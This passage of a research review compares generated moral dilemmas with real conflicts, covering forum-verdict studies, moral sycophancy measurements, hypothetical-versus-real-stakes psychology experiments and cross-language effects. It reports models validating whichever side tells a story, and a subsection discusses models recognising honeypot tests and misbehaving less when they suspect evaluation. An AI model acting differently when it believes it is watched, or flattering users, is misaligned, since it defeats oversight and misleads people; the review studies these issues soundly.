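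The other models showed nearly the same gap as GPT-5, so GPT-5 recognizing its own work can't be the whole explanation. Its compromises may also have been better. Two expert raters gave them much higher marks than the human-written ones for combining the values on both sides, and slightly higher marks for fitting the scenario. But people chose GPT-5's compromises only three points more often, and the difference should have been larger if quality explained the gap. The models may have been responding to a writing style that models share. However, the two groups of dilemmas were different, so the cause can't be determined from this comparison.

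In an ordinary generated dilemma, one model writes both options, so a preference for model-written text doesn't necessarily favor either one. That preference could distort a test that adds model-written solutions to options taken from real life.

Adding options also changed which values the models seemed to hold. Choi and colleagues used another model to label the value behind each choice. In the dilemmas based on film plots, the share of choices labeled "freedom" fell by 4.4 to 7.5 points for the seven models they report, but by only 0.8 points for people. A ranking of a model's values from two-option dilemmas may therefore change when the model has other options. When the conflict was about safety or security, however, both people and models tended to choose one of the original options rather than a compromise.

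### Real accounts on which people disagree

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) write in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* that most work comparing models with the forum, including Sachdeva and van Nuenen's, uses the majority verdict. They wanted to know whether models also reproduce the disagreement behind it. They collected 22,451 "Am I the Asshole?" posts from the second half of 2024 and kept every reader's verdict of "at fault" or "not at fault". They had GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's usual phrases, then discarded any retelling that it still associated with the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas, or 7.2% of the posts.

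Each model gave as many verdicts on a dilemma as readers had. The gap is the absolute difference between the share of readers who found the behavior acceptable and the share of the model's verdicts that did. GPT models had an average gap of 25 percentage points, and pooling the answers of several models reduced it to 22. The gaps were small when at least 90% of readers agreed, but the GPT models' gap rose to about 34 points when readers were almost evenly split.

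Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because it would appear even in a model that always gave the majority's verdict. That model's gap would be 5 points when 95% of readers agree and 45 points when 55% agree. The 1,618 dilemmas are spread evenly over five levels of agreement, from 50–60% to 90–100%, so its average gap would be about 25 points, the same as the GPT models' average. A large gap in contested cases may therefore mean only that a model keeps giving the same answer. That is a fault in a model meant to represent a range of opinion, but not obviously in an adviser, since a thoughtful friend would also give the same answer if asked 30 times.

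In an earlier version of the paper, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025) report that models defaulted to a single verdict in contested cases, usually "acceptable". This tendency matters more for advice, because people who ask about a conflict that divides readers would mostly hear that they had done nothing wrong.

Models also gave less varied reasons than people did. The ten values that models mentioned most made up 81.6% of all their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2%. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Some difference is expected, because thousands of readers wrote the human reasons and ten models wrote the others. Russo and colleagues reduced the difference by prompting models with a different mix of values for each answer, drawn from those that people mention on the same topic. This also cut the gap in verdicts from 22 points to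 8, and from 24 to 11 on 300 new posts.

None of these figures measures whether a model is right. A forum majority is the opinion of the readers who chose to comment, and they can be wrong even when they all agree.

### The same conflict from both sides

A test can avoid relying on the majority by checking whether a model's own verdicts are consistent. If a model clears a mother in a quarrel with her daughter, it should not also clear the daughter when she tells the same story. Moral sycophancy is siding with whoever tells the story. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests for it using 1,591 forum posts in which readers had cleared the writer. GPT-4o rewrote each post from the point of view of the person in the wrong.

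Let *aᵢ* be 1 if the model clears the original writer of post *i*, and 0 otherwise. Let *bᵢ* be the same for the rewritten version. The rate of moral sycophancy over *n* posts is

*M* = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *aₙbₙ*) / *n*.

The average rate across 11 models was 48%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest rate, at 15%, followed by GPT-5 at 22%. GPT-4o's rate was 40%, and Llama 3 8B's was 68%. In one pair, a parent told their daughter, "You know nothing, you are young and stupid," during an argument about birth control. GPT-4o cleared both of them, while Gemini cleared only the daughter.

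ELEPHANT also measures three other ways of protecting a user's self-image: validating the user's feelings or views, avoiding direct guidance, and accepting the user's framing of a problem without questioning its assumptions. On 3,027 requests for advice, models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%. On 2,000 posts where forum readers had blamed the writer, every model except Gemini was still far more validating than the readers.

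The test depends on GPT-4o's rewrites keeping the important details, because a model can reasonably find neither person at fault if the rewrite omits the worst thing the narrator did. In a five-week course project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. The rate was also lower for DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering, than for DeepSeek V3 (49% and 66%).

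A model could also get a high score by rarely finding anyone at fault. In the main test it could answer only "at fault" or "not at fault", so a model that judges that neither person did much wrong will answer "not at fault" for both. A model that cleared 70% of narrators at random would clear both sides 49% of the time.

One of Cheng and colleagues' attempts to reduce sycophancy helps separate these explanations. They put the stories in the third person, so that the user was no longer one of the people in the quarrel. GPT-4o then validated both sides in 29% of pairs, down from 69%. But the share of pairs in which it cleared both people fell only from 40% to 35%, and for Llama 3.3 70B that share hardly changed. The warm language seems to have depended largely on the user being part of the quarrel. Clearing both people probably had more to do with leniency, or with how the story was told in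 each version.

Other evidence suggests that the way a conflict is told affects models' verdicts. Russo and colleagues compared models' verdicts on the original posts with readers' verdicts, using a measure of divergence that is 0 when the two distributions are identical. Models were much worse at matching readers who thought the writer was wrong. The divergence was 0.12 when more than 90% of readers had supported the writer and over 0.35 when more than 90% had blamed the writer. After GPT-4o-mini retold the posts, the two figures were 0.12 and 0.14.

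The retellings kept the main facts but changed the narration. Readers of the retellings and readers of the originals gave similar answers about who was involved and what the dispute was about, with 86% to 92% agreement. But the examples that Russo and colleagues print are short, neutral, third-person summaries, much like generated dilemmas. A bias that appears when the person involved tells the story can therefore go unnoticed in a tidy retelling. It may also go unnoticed in generated dilemmas, because they often have a neutral narrator.

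### Why this isn't yet a comparison of generated and real cases

The retold forum posts are the closest these studies come to a matched comparison, in which the same models judge a real case and a generated one about the same kind of conflict. But both versions describe a real event, and retelling it leaves its subject, its stakes and how evenly matched the two sides are mostly unchanged. A dilemma that a model invents may differ in these ways too.

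The other designs are further from a matched comparison. Adding noise to a generated vignette shows whether a model can ignore the noise, but the underlying conflict is still generated. Shaw and colleagues tested the same models on short test questions and real posts, but the questions and posts differed in length, format and subject. ELEPHANT pairs each real post with a model-written one, but the model-written post deliberately takes the other side.

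Without a matched comparison, nobody can say how much of a model's performance on generated dilemmas carries over to real conflicts. The two experiments by Kilov and colleagues and the retold forum posts suggest that generated dilemmas make models look better than they are, but neither result rules out other explanations, such as the difference in stories between the two experiments.

It is also unclear whether the model that does best on generated dilemmas would do best on real conflicts. If every model scored 20 points lower on real conflicts, their ranking would stay the same. Existing results give some reason to doubt that rankings carry over, because models can rank very differently even on two tests that both use messier material. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest at noticing relevant features in the naturalistic vignettes, but were the two models least likely to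 clear both sides of a forum conflict.

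## What changes when the stakes are real

In all of those tests, the model's answer affected no one. Psychologists have the same problem when they give people hypothetical dilemmas, but they can check the answers against what people do with real money or an electric shock machine.

### Complaints about trolley problems

Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting External Validity*, criticize research that relies on "sacrificial dilemmas", in which the only way to save a group is to harm someone else. The trolley problem is the best-known example. They argue that these dilemmas strike people as funny, are unlike anything in ordinary life, and don't engage the same mental processes as other moral situations.

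In a survey of undergraduates, 33% said they had laughed at least a little at the version of the trolley problem in which someone diverts the trolley with a switch, and 63% said the same of the footbridge version, in which someone stops the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it. People who are laughing may not be taking the deaths seriously. The students also rated the trolley problems as much less realistic than short scenarios about abortion and gay marriage.

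To test the last complaint, Bauman and colleagues relied on people's tendency to feel uncomfortable around those who disagree with their strong moral convictions. With trolley problems, only the minority of participants who found the cases fairly realistic reacted this way. Excluding participants who doubted the scenarios doesn't fully solve the problem. According to Bauman and colleagues, a 2009 study by Joshua Greene and others did this, but doubts about whether the events could happen still affected the remaining participants' choices.

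Generated dilemmas about everyday life avoid some of these problems. Few people would laugh at a dilemma about a guest who dislikes the food, or find it hard to believe. Bauman and colleagues recommend more realistic settings, such as the allocation of scarce medical care, which generated sets already include. But even a believable story may not engage people as a real decision would, because they don't have to live with the result.

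### Money against another person's pain

In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues gave 20 people £20 each. In each of 20 rounds, a participant could spend up to £1 to weaken or cancel an electric shock to another volunteer. Participants could keep whatever they had left, multiplied by a random factor of up to ten. They had met the other volunteer and felt a mild sample shock, and after each choice they watched a video of the volunteer's hand. The volunteer was actually working with the researchers, and the videos were recordings of earlier shocks.

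Another 26 people read a short description of the experiment and said they would keep, on average, £1.53. The people who faced the choice for real kept an average of £12.52, and every one of them kept something. When the researchers surveyed 88 others, 74% predicted the opposite, that participants would keep less money when the stakes were real.

The two groups also faced different kinds of choice. The written version asked people whether they would spend the £20 to stop all the shocks or keep it. The average and spread of their answers match what would result if two people kept the full £20 and the other 24 kept nothing. People in the real version made 20 small decisions and could compromise in each one, so the £11 gap can't be due only to real stakes.

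In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues kept the money and shocks imaginary but added detail to the hypothetical version in steps. They first wrote a longer description, then had people go through the 20 rounds on a computer. In the most detailed version, people also met the other volunteer and felt the sample shock. People kept more money at each step, and in the last version they kept about as much as people deciding about real money and shocks. Only 15 people took part in that version, so a modest difference could have gone undetected. Still, the result suggests that the detail and format of the hypothetical version explain much of the gap between hypothetical and real choices.

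*Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) also found a large shift without real stakes. Some participants read the footbridge case, while others stood on the bridge in virtual reality and could push the man with a joystick. Of the 20 people who read it, 20% said pushing him was acceptable and 10% said they would do it. Of the 20 in virtual reality, 70% pushed him. In a repeat with 60 members of the public, 10% of readers approved of pushing him and 63% of those in virtual reality did it.

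These groups were small, but chance is very unlikely to explain such large differences. Besides making the scene vivid, the virtual version had a voice that told participants they could save the people on the track by pushing the man, and that if they were going to do it, they should do it now. Some participants may simply have followed the suggestion.

### Shocks to mice and losses in a quiz

Real stakes don't always make people more selfish. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, showed 192 students two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. They told each student that a machine would give the five mice a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds, unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. The machine never gave a shock. Another 83 students read about the same situation and said what they would do.

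*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) reports that 34% of the students who read about the mice chose to let the shock reach all five, compared with 16% of those who saw the cages. The students who saw the cages had answered ten trolley-style dilemmas a week or two earlier. Their answers didn't predict what they chose, but did predict some of what they thought and felt about it.

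Quinlan and Cohen doubt the popular theory that such choices are a contest between emotion and reasoning. On that theory, the students who pressed the button had reasoned about the total harm. Quinlan and Cohen suggest a simpler explanation, that everyone weighs the options the same way but circumstances affect how readily they act. A student with a timer running may be quicker to press a button than one filling in a form, without caring any more about the five mice. Researchers who infer a model's values from its choice between two actions could likewise mistake a readiness to act for a difference in values.

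Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, used real money in a quiz with 202 people. When six players had each won at least £10, the researchers stopped the quiz and threatened to take the winnings from five of them. Some of the other participants could press a button to save the five, but then the sixth player would lose instead. About 78% of these deciders pressed it. The remaining participants only gave their opinion, and of those who took a side, about 57% thought the decider should press the button. On average, people rated pressing it as slightly wrong. So the result depended on whether the researchers asked what was right, asked what someone should do, or watched what people did.

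Gold and colleagues had also asked 1,215 people about imaginary cases. In a runaway train case, more people thought that a passenger should intervene than that a bystander should. In a quiz show case, people were more willing to have an audience member intervene than a contestant, most clearly when the prizes were large. But in the real quiz, 67% of observers who took a side thought a contestant should press the button, compared with 47% for an audience member.

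Judgments in the real quiz were therefore closer to those in the far-fetched train case than to those in the imaginary quiz. The difference was only just statistically significant, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a familiar setting makes a dilemma a good predictor of real judgments.

### A trolley problem with people

In a more recent experiment, the shocks were real, and participants had to choose who would receive them. Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, describes how each participant entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant chose to give it to the third person instead. *Beyond Hypotheticals*, an abstract of the study, reports 438 participants.

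Participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier predicted their real choices to some extent. The preprint, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, calls the prediction moderate, while Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". Some participants had to touch the third person to select them and others could do it from a distance, but this made no significant difference to their choices.

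The participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third of them switched, mainly to spread the pain more fairly. Bostyn reports that a person's first choice did not predict the second. Both findings can be true if one option was much more popular. For example, if 79% of people redirected the shock each time and their two choices were unrelated, about a third would switch.

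Some participants let the two people receive the shock because they thought it was worse to suffer alone. Others didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim. A researcher who saw only the choice might conclude that both groups were following a rule against harming people. Generated dilemmas that label each action with a value can lead to the same mistake. Few of them include a second round in which someone has already been hurt.

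### The case for hypothetical dilemmas

A hypothetical dilemma can separate causes that a single real choice mixes together. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, illustrate this with people who score high on psychopathy. They are more willing than others to sacrifice one person to save five, which could mean that they care more about the five or less about harming the one. Since saving the five also requires action, some people may refuse only because they prefer not to intervene.

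Their solution is to write four versions of each dilemma, based on real events. In one set, you run a hospital where a student has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, you can stop the virus from spreading by giving the student a drug that will kill her. In the other two, you can save her life by letting her leave quarantine, which may spread the virus. Within each pair, the virus is deadly to children and older people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other. One way to score the answers is to calculate two differences:

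- Sensitivity to consequences = P(act | benefits exceed costs) − P(act | costs exceed benefits)
- Sensitivity to norms = P(act | a norm requires the act) − P(act | a norm forbids it)

Here P(act | …) is the share of cases of the given kind in which the person acts. The overall share of cases in which they act measures their general willingness to intervene. The mouse experiment had only one of the four versions, in which acting reduced the total harm but meant directing a shock at a mouse that would otherwise have been safe. It therefore can't show whether the students in the room cared more about the total harm, cared less about harming the single mouse, or were just more willing to act. Researchers could hardly run all four versions with real shocks, though a language model can write them in seconds.

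Some patterns also carry over from hypothetical cases to real ones. Gold and colleagues report that in their other work, people judged real decisions about small economic losses much as they judged the standard trolley cases. In the newer shock experiment, hypothetical choices also predicted real ones, though only modestly.

Another defense is that a single action is a poor measure of a person's tendencies. Suppose the true correlation between what people say and how they tend to act is *r*. If the questionnaire has reliability *R*₁ and the measure of behavior has reliability *R*₂, the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

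*r* × √(*R*₁ × *R*₂).

The ten-dilemma questionnaire in the mouse study had a reliability of 0.86. Suppose the true correlation, *r*, is 0.5 and a single button press has a reliability of 0.2, both invented figures. The expected observed correlation is then about 0.21. Answers to many dilemmas can be much more stable than one action. In a study that Gawronski and Ng cite, scores for people's sensitivity to consequences and to norms correlated above 0.8 with the same scores a month later.

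This argument can explain a weak link better than no link, because a study of 192 people would usually detect a correlation of 0.21. The questionnaire in the mouse study may also have matched the behavior poorly, since students rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice a person, while the experiment measured what they did to mice.

### What stakes could mean for a model

A language model's decisions can matter a great deal to other people, even though the model has no £20 to keep and feels no shock. A user may follow its advice about a parent's medical care, and a model acting as a software agent may send an email that its user can't take back.

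The students in the mouse experiment could see the cages, but a model mostly learns about the stakes from text. It might receive the same words from a worried daughter and from a researcher who invented her. Unless something else distinguishes the two cases, the model cannot respond to them differently.

*TPvG* (Zhang, Yu and Liu, 2026) turned FeldmanHall and colleagues' experiment into text and gave it to 11 models. It covered all five versions, from the short description to one detailing how the other volunteer's hand moved after each shock. The table shows the average amount kept out of £20.

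| Version | People | 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | £1.53 | £0.36 |
| Longer description | More than with the short description | £0.55 |
| 20 separate rounds | More again | £7.28 |
| Rounds, after meeting the volunteer and a sample shock | About the same as in the real version | £7.31 |
| "Real" version | £12.52 | £4.86 |

In both one-shot versions, ten of the 11 models gave up all the money to prevent the shocks. When they decided round by round, nine of the 11 kept more than they had with the short description. GPT-4o, for example, went from keeping nothing to keeping £8.14. Its one-shot answers were a poor predictor of what it did over 20 rounds of the same story.

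The change in the question may explain much of this. In the one-shot versions, the question was what the model would choose to do, while in the others it was how much the model would spend in this round. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, kept exactly £10 every time in two of the versions. It may have offered 50p in each round because that was the middle of the range. If so, we can learn little from its answers about how it weighs pain against money.

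The models kept less money when the text described the volunteer's hand, and the drop was significant for four of them. People had kept about the same amount when the money and shocks became real, although the paper's introduction wrongly says that they kept less. This comparison is weak because nothing was real in any of the models' versions, and the final version only added a description of the harm. The models are also old, so newer ones may behave differently. The study shows that a model's choices can depend on the format of a case and on whether the text describes the harm, but it doesn't measure the effect of real stakes.

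### Judging a case and acting on the judgment

A generated dilemma presents a moral problem to be judged. A software agent has to act on such a problem while working on something else and, like people, may not do what it would have recommended. In the quiz, most deciders pressed the button, although on average they rated pressing it as slightly wrong. The shock task hints at a similar gap in models, since most of them gave up all the money when asked once but kept some of it when paying round by round. A model could therefore score well on a test made up only of dilemmas and still behave badly when it has a job to do.

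If a model calls an action harmful but then takes it in a scenario that describes the victim as a real person, it may have focused on its task and given too little weight to the victim. Or it may not have believed that the victim was real, since a researcher can make that claim in an invented scenario too. The remedy is different training in the first case and better evidence that the victim is real in the second.

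### When models suspect a test

A short dilemma with two labeled options is obviously an exercise, which is fine if researchers only want to know what a model thinks is right. Artificiality is a problem when they want to know what the model would do, and so build a scenario that is supposed to look real. A honeypot test, for example, gives a model an invented opportunity to misbehave.

Models can sometimes tell that a test scenario is invented. Scenarios written by a language model may be as tidy as generated dilemmas, with a single temptation that is suspiciously easy to find. Real work is full of old files and unfinished tasks unrelated to any moral question. Models may also have read about earlier tests in their training data.

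The reasoning a model writes before it acts may mention that the situation could be a test. This doesn't show that the model believes it is being tested, and a cautious model might mention the possibility during real work too. To know how well a model can tell tests from real tasks, researchers would need to count how often it mentions this possibility in each.

Suspicion distorts a test only if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *s* of cases, misbehaves at rate *a* when it does, and misbehaves at rate *b* when it doesn't. Its overall rate of misbehavior is

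*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model suspects a test in 90% of test cases (*s*), and that it misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test (*a*) and 10% when it doesn't (*b*). It would misbehave in 1.9% of test cases. If it suspected a test in only 20% of its real work, it would misbehave in 8.2% of real cases, more than four times as often. If *a* and *b* were equal, the suspicion would make no difference.

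The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. If a new model misbehaves less often in a test than an older one but more often suspects that it is being tested, it may be better behaved, better at recognizing tests, or both.

Psychologists deal with suspicion by asking participants about it afterward. FeldmanHall and colleagues left out four people who had serious doubts about the setup. Researchers can look for similar doubts in a model's written reasoning, although a model may not write down everything that affects its behavior. But if the model suspected a test in 90% of cases, as in the hypothetical example, leaving those cases out would leave only ten in every hundred.

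## Comparisons across countries and languages

A set of dilemmas can be culturally skewed in two ways. It can leave out conflicts that are common in some countries, which affects each topic's share of the set. Models can also resolve its conflicts in ways that people in some countries would find strange, which affects the models' scores on each topic. Translating the set into Hindi may change those scores, but each topic will still make up the same share of the set.

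### The two axes of the World Values Survey

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries the same questions about religion, politics, and economic and social life. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the answers to place societies on a map with two axes, described in the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023). One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how important religion is in a society. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as quality of life and equality for women and foreigners.

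Chiu and colleagues sorted the value labels in DailyDilemmas by these axes and found more dilemmas about survival and self-expression than about tradition and secular-rational values. They infer that GPT-4, which wrote the dilemmas, emphasizes well-being, self-expression and security over religion, family and authority. They suggest that GPT-4 may reflect the preferences of English-speaking countries such as the United States, which strongly favor self-expression over survival.

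The count is evidence of what the dilemmas are about, but not of which values their writer prefers. A dilemma about leaving a secure job for a more fulfilling one belongs on the survival and self-expression axis whichever choice its writer would favor. The models' answers are better evidence of preference. All six models that Chiu and colleagues tested favored self-expression over survival. On the other axis, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B tended to give up secular-rational values, while the other four tended to choose them.

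Newer models may also give tradition more weight in a concrete conflict than in a questionnaire. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' answers to a standard values questionnaire with their answers to generated conflicts. Tradition and benevolence (concern for people close to you) ranked higher in the conflicts for all ten models, with average rises of 0.78 and 0.64 points on a six-point scale. But the conflicts set tradition only against independence, excitement and pleasure, and it might have ranked lower against fairness to strangers.

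### How the skew gets in

The first route is through the seeds. DailyDilemmas took its seeds from Social Chemistry, which *C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes as grounded mainly in English-language and Western settings. A duty that English speakers rarely write about will rarely become a seed, even if the model knows a lot about it.

Basing a dataset on a theory of values can also exclude some conflicts. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten values in a circle so that opposing values face each other. They kept 12 of the 45 possible pairs, all from opposite sides of the circle. A man whose wife and mother both need him on the same evening must choose between two acts of benevolence, so his conflict can't appear in their dataset.

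Lists of topics have a similar effect. Yuan and colleagues used 23 areas of life, with separate entries for "workplace", "business" and "corporate", one for family and none for religion. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, took values for their generated training dilemmas from the World Values Survey questionnaire, which should have brought in more religion and tradition. But they spread the dilemmas over government, medicine, business, journalism, education and technology, and a quarrel about an arranged marriage doesn't fit easily under any of these.

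Geng and colleagues told their models to use generic names and places to avoid specific cultural references. This removes local duties, whereas a balanced set of dilemmas might include some families in which everyone expects the eldest son to house his parents and others in which nobody does. If a set includes neither, readers and models fill in their own defaults.

Generic stories also contain assumptions. Geng and colleagues' dilemma about street artists names no country, but the artists lack two permits only because the office has a backlog. In a city where officials expect a bribe to clear a backlog, the artists would face a different conflict.

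### Who looks after aging parents

Dilemmas about the care of older relatives depend heavily on these assumptions. In a vignette that GPT-5.4 wrote for Kilov and colleagues, the Patel family gathers every New Year to divide up the care of its aging members. Anika wants to pay an agency instead, partly because the ritual often pressures the same women into unpaid work. Her father says the tradition binds the family together and teaches younger members their duties.

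The surname suggests an Indian family, but the vignette omits where they live, whether the older relatives have pensions, whether good care is available to buy, and whether custom makes a particular son or daughter-in-law responsible. Each of these could change what Anika owes her family.

The Chinese test *CMoralEval* makes filial piety, a child's duty to parents, one of its five basic principles, along with goodness, ritual, diligence and innovation. Any action that violates one of them counts as wrong. Anika's plan might pass if the agency looked after her relatives well, but leaving her father to cope alone would not. The five moral foundations that Chiu and colleagues applied to DailyDilemmas include no separate duty to parents, so the same obligation would have to fall under care, loyalty or authority. This difference is between two research teams' standards and doesn't measure how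 families in China and the United States actually share the work of caring for relatives.

### Dilemmas from non-English sources

A dataset in many languages doesn't necessarily contain conflicts from many cultures. Kumar and Jurgens (2025) introduced UniMoral, which covers Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* They began with 16 dilemmas from established psychology tests and had a Llama model write 144 variations. They added 200 cases from Reddit forums, which another Llama model rephrased as dilemmas with two options. A translation program then translated all of them into the other five languages, and people checked the results.

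Only UniMoral's answers, not its scenarios, are specific to each language. The answers suggest some differences in how people resolve the same conflict. For example, sacred values had more influence on the decisions of Hindi and Arabic speakers, while politeness had more influence on those of Chinese speakers. But the answers can't show which conflicts speakers of each language face. Later users of the dataset can easily miss this limit. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) describes the scenarios as collected independently in each language, which contradicts Kumar and Jurgens' account.

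Lee and colleagues tried to improve on translation by adapting 345 English situations to five other languages and their cultures. A model proposed the changes and native speakers corrected them. For example, Thanksgiving or a Wendy's restaurant would make little sense in a Korean story, and Amazon could become the Korean company Naver. When a situation seemed entirely irrelevant to a culture, the researchers could drop it. Six full versions would have contained 2,070 situations, and the final set has 1,852, so they seem to have dropped about a tenth. Because every situation is adapted from an English one, this method can't add a Korean conflict that has no American counterpart.

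CMoralEval draws on local events, taken from 833 episodes of a Chinese television program about moral questions and 229 incidents from newspapers and academic papers. Professional ethics accounts for 43.3% of its cases and family morality for 12.1%, though a case can belong to more than one category. By contrast, Yudkin and colleagues found far more posts about family than about work on "Am I the Asshole?".

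That contrast may be due more to the sources than to the two countries. Television producers and journalists choose stories of public interest, while forum users write about whatever is bothering them. CMoralEval also resembles generated sets in form, because ChatGPT helped to write it. Each case has one correct answer, so even its "dilemmas" are closer to temptations than to choices between two good reasons.

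Wu and colleagues built a much larger Chinese resource, C-VARC. It contains 257,609 short rules of behavior from sources including the *People's Daily* and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. They paired conflicting rules to produce 404,505 dilemmas. Yet 27% of the rules in the initial collection came from Social Chemistry and another English-language collection, after a model had filtered them for fit with Chinese values.

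The standard for that fit was China's official list of "core socialist values". Human reviewers then removed rules unrelated to the list and, where they could, rewrote rules that conflicted with it. C-VARC can therefore show how models handle conflicts within this framework, but it is unlikely to include a person whose conscience conflicts with the framework. C-VARC and CMoralEval both add conflicts that English collections may lack, but neither is a sample of what people in China argue about.

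### Does the language change the verdict?

Even a set of dilemmas with a fair mix of subjects could draw one-sided answers. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six models about people who witness a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The models usually said reporting the crime was right, and closeness to the criminal made little difference. They predicted that people would often protect a relative, but said they themselves would report the crime. The study didn't compare countries, but this advice would suit some families, and perhaps some societies, better than others.

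*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) tested whether the same model gives different verdicts in English and Chinese. In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when given the story in English and sided with them when given a Chinese translation.

The change might have come from the language of the story or the language in which the model reasoned. To separate the two, Li and colleagues translated 847 English forum posts into Chinese and 1,048 Chinese cases adapted from CMoralEval into English. Nine models judged each version twice, once with instructions to reason in English and once with instructions to reason in Chinese.

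Let *Y*(*a*, *b*) be the percentage of narrators that a model finds at fault when the story is in language *a* and the model reasons in language *b*. With E for English and C for Chinese, the two effects are

story effect = ½ × (|*Y*(C, E) − *Y*(E, E)| + |*Y*(C, C) − *Y*(E, C)|)

reasoning effect = ½ × (|*Y*(E, C) − *Y*(E, E)| + |*Y*(C, C) − *Y*(C, E)|).

On the forum posts, the average story effect was 3.5 percentage points and the average reasoning effect was 7.2. The results on the Chinese cases were almost the same. Models were generally more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese, but the moral concerns that best predicted a harsh verdict stayed in much the same order (an average rank correlation of 0.88). Li and colleagues conclude that the models keep the same priorities but apply them less strictly.

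On the forum posts, changing the story's language moved the overall percentage less than changing the language of reasoning did, but it reversed about as many individual verdicts. Those reversals must have gone in both directions and largely canceled out. Reasoning in Chinese was about a quarter as long, so some of the leniency may come from less deliberation. Some models, especially Chinese ones, often kept reasoning in Chinese when told to use English.

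Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested a possible reason why models' moral judgments differ across languages. People who live with corrupt officials may write about bribery and tax evasion differently from people whose institutions work well, and models may learn this difference from what each group writes. Powdthavee predicted that models' judgments would vary more across languages when the right answer depends on whether institutions work, and that the difference between two languages would grow with the difference between their speakers' institutions, as measured by indices of corruption, rule of law and press freedom.

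The first study began with 24 English vignettes, 15 about institutions and nine about private matters such as deceiving a friend. GPT-4o produced two versions of each in nine languages, including Danish, Chinese, Hindi and Bengali. Automatic checks and model judges screened the versions for qualities including cultural authenticity. Six models then rated how acceptable an action was on a scale from 1 to 5, and 48,128 of the 51,840 planned ratings were usable.

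Neither prediction held. The standard deviation across languages averaged 0.19 points for the institutional vignettes and 0.20 for the private ones. Differences between languages correlated only weakly with differences between institutions (0.38, not statistically significant). Language accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation in ratings.

Powdthavee suspected that openly naming a bribe or a corrupt office led models to give the same trained response in every language. A second study therefore added 15 vignettes that left the state of the institutions unclear. (The paper repeats the target of 51,840 ratings, but the parts it lists for this study add up to 42,120.) The results were mixed:

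- Ratings of the unclear vignettes varied more across languages than ratings of the private ones. But the main planned comparison, with vignettes that named the institutional failure, fell short of significance (*p* = 0.086).
- For the unclear vignettes, the correlation with institutional differences was 0.16 and not significant. It rose to 0.52 when Powdthavee left out Chinese, a choice made after seeing the results.
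- That correlation was significantly higher than the one for the explicit vignettes (*p* = 0.036), as planned. But the calculation treats all 36 pairs of languages as independent, although each language appears in eight of them.

Translation could also explain part of the extra variation. The unclear vignettes had only one version in each language, whereas the others had two, which the study averaged. An odd translation would therefore have distorted the ratings of the unclear vignettes more.

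The two vignettes with the least variation in this condition were about favoring relatives over better-qualified people, a subject on which one might expect cultures to differ considerably. The models may treat nepotism alike in every language, or the vignettes may lack family obligations that a local writer would have thought of. All the vignettes were first written in English, and screening for cultural authenticity can catch foreign-sounding phrases without adding those obligations.

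### English on both sides

The records of real conflicts have a similar skew. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that 48% of Reddit's traffic comes from the United States, with about 6% each from Britain and Canada. The surveys by Yudkin and colleagues, Bhatia and colleagues, and Acas covered only people in the United States or Great Britain, so they don't correct for this.

Agreement between generated and real dilemmas shows less when both come from the same language and culture. Chiu and colleagues compared their generated collection, DailyDilemmas, with Reddit posts, and both were in English and often about American life. If both seldom mention a brother's duty to pay for his sister's wedding, for example, the comparison will find no difference on that point. Differences between the two are more informative, because a shared language can't explain them. If DailyDilemmas turned out to contain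 far fewer quarrels about unmet expectations than the forum, something other than language would have to be the cause, such as the three-sentence format.

Li and colleagues' two collections show how hard it is to compare countries fairly. The English posts from an advice forum were mostly about families, and the Chinese cases from a television program were mostly about institutions. This could reflect a difference between the forum and the program rather than between America and China, because the collections also differ in who chose the stories and why. A fairer comparison would use people's own accounts from a Chinese or Hindi forum and sort them by the same method as the English posts.

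## Experiments that train models on generated dilemmas

Generated dilemmas may teach a model something useful even if they don't closely resemble real conflicts. To test this, researchers train a model on generated dilemmas and test it on other cases, using two main methods. In fine-tuning, they continue training an already trained model on a smaller set of chosen examples, which makes it more likely to write similar text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

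### How far the test is from the training

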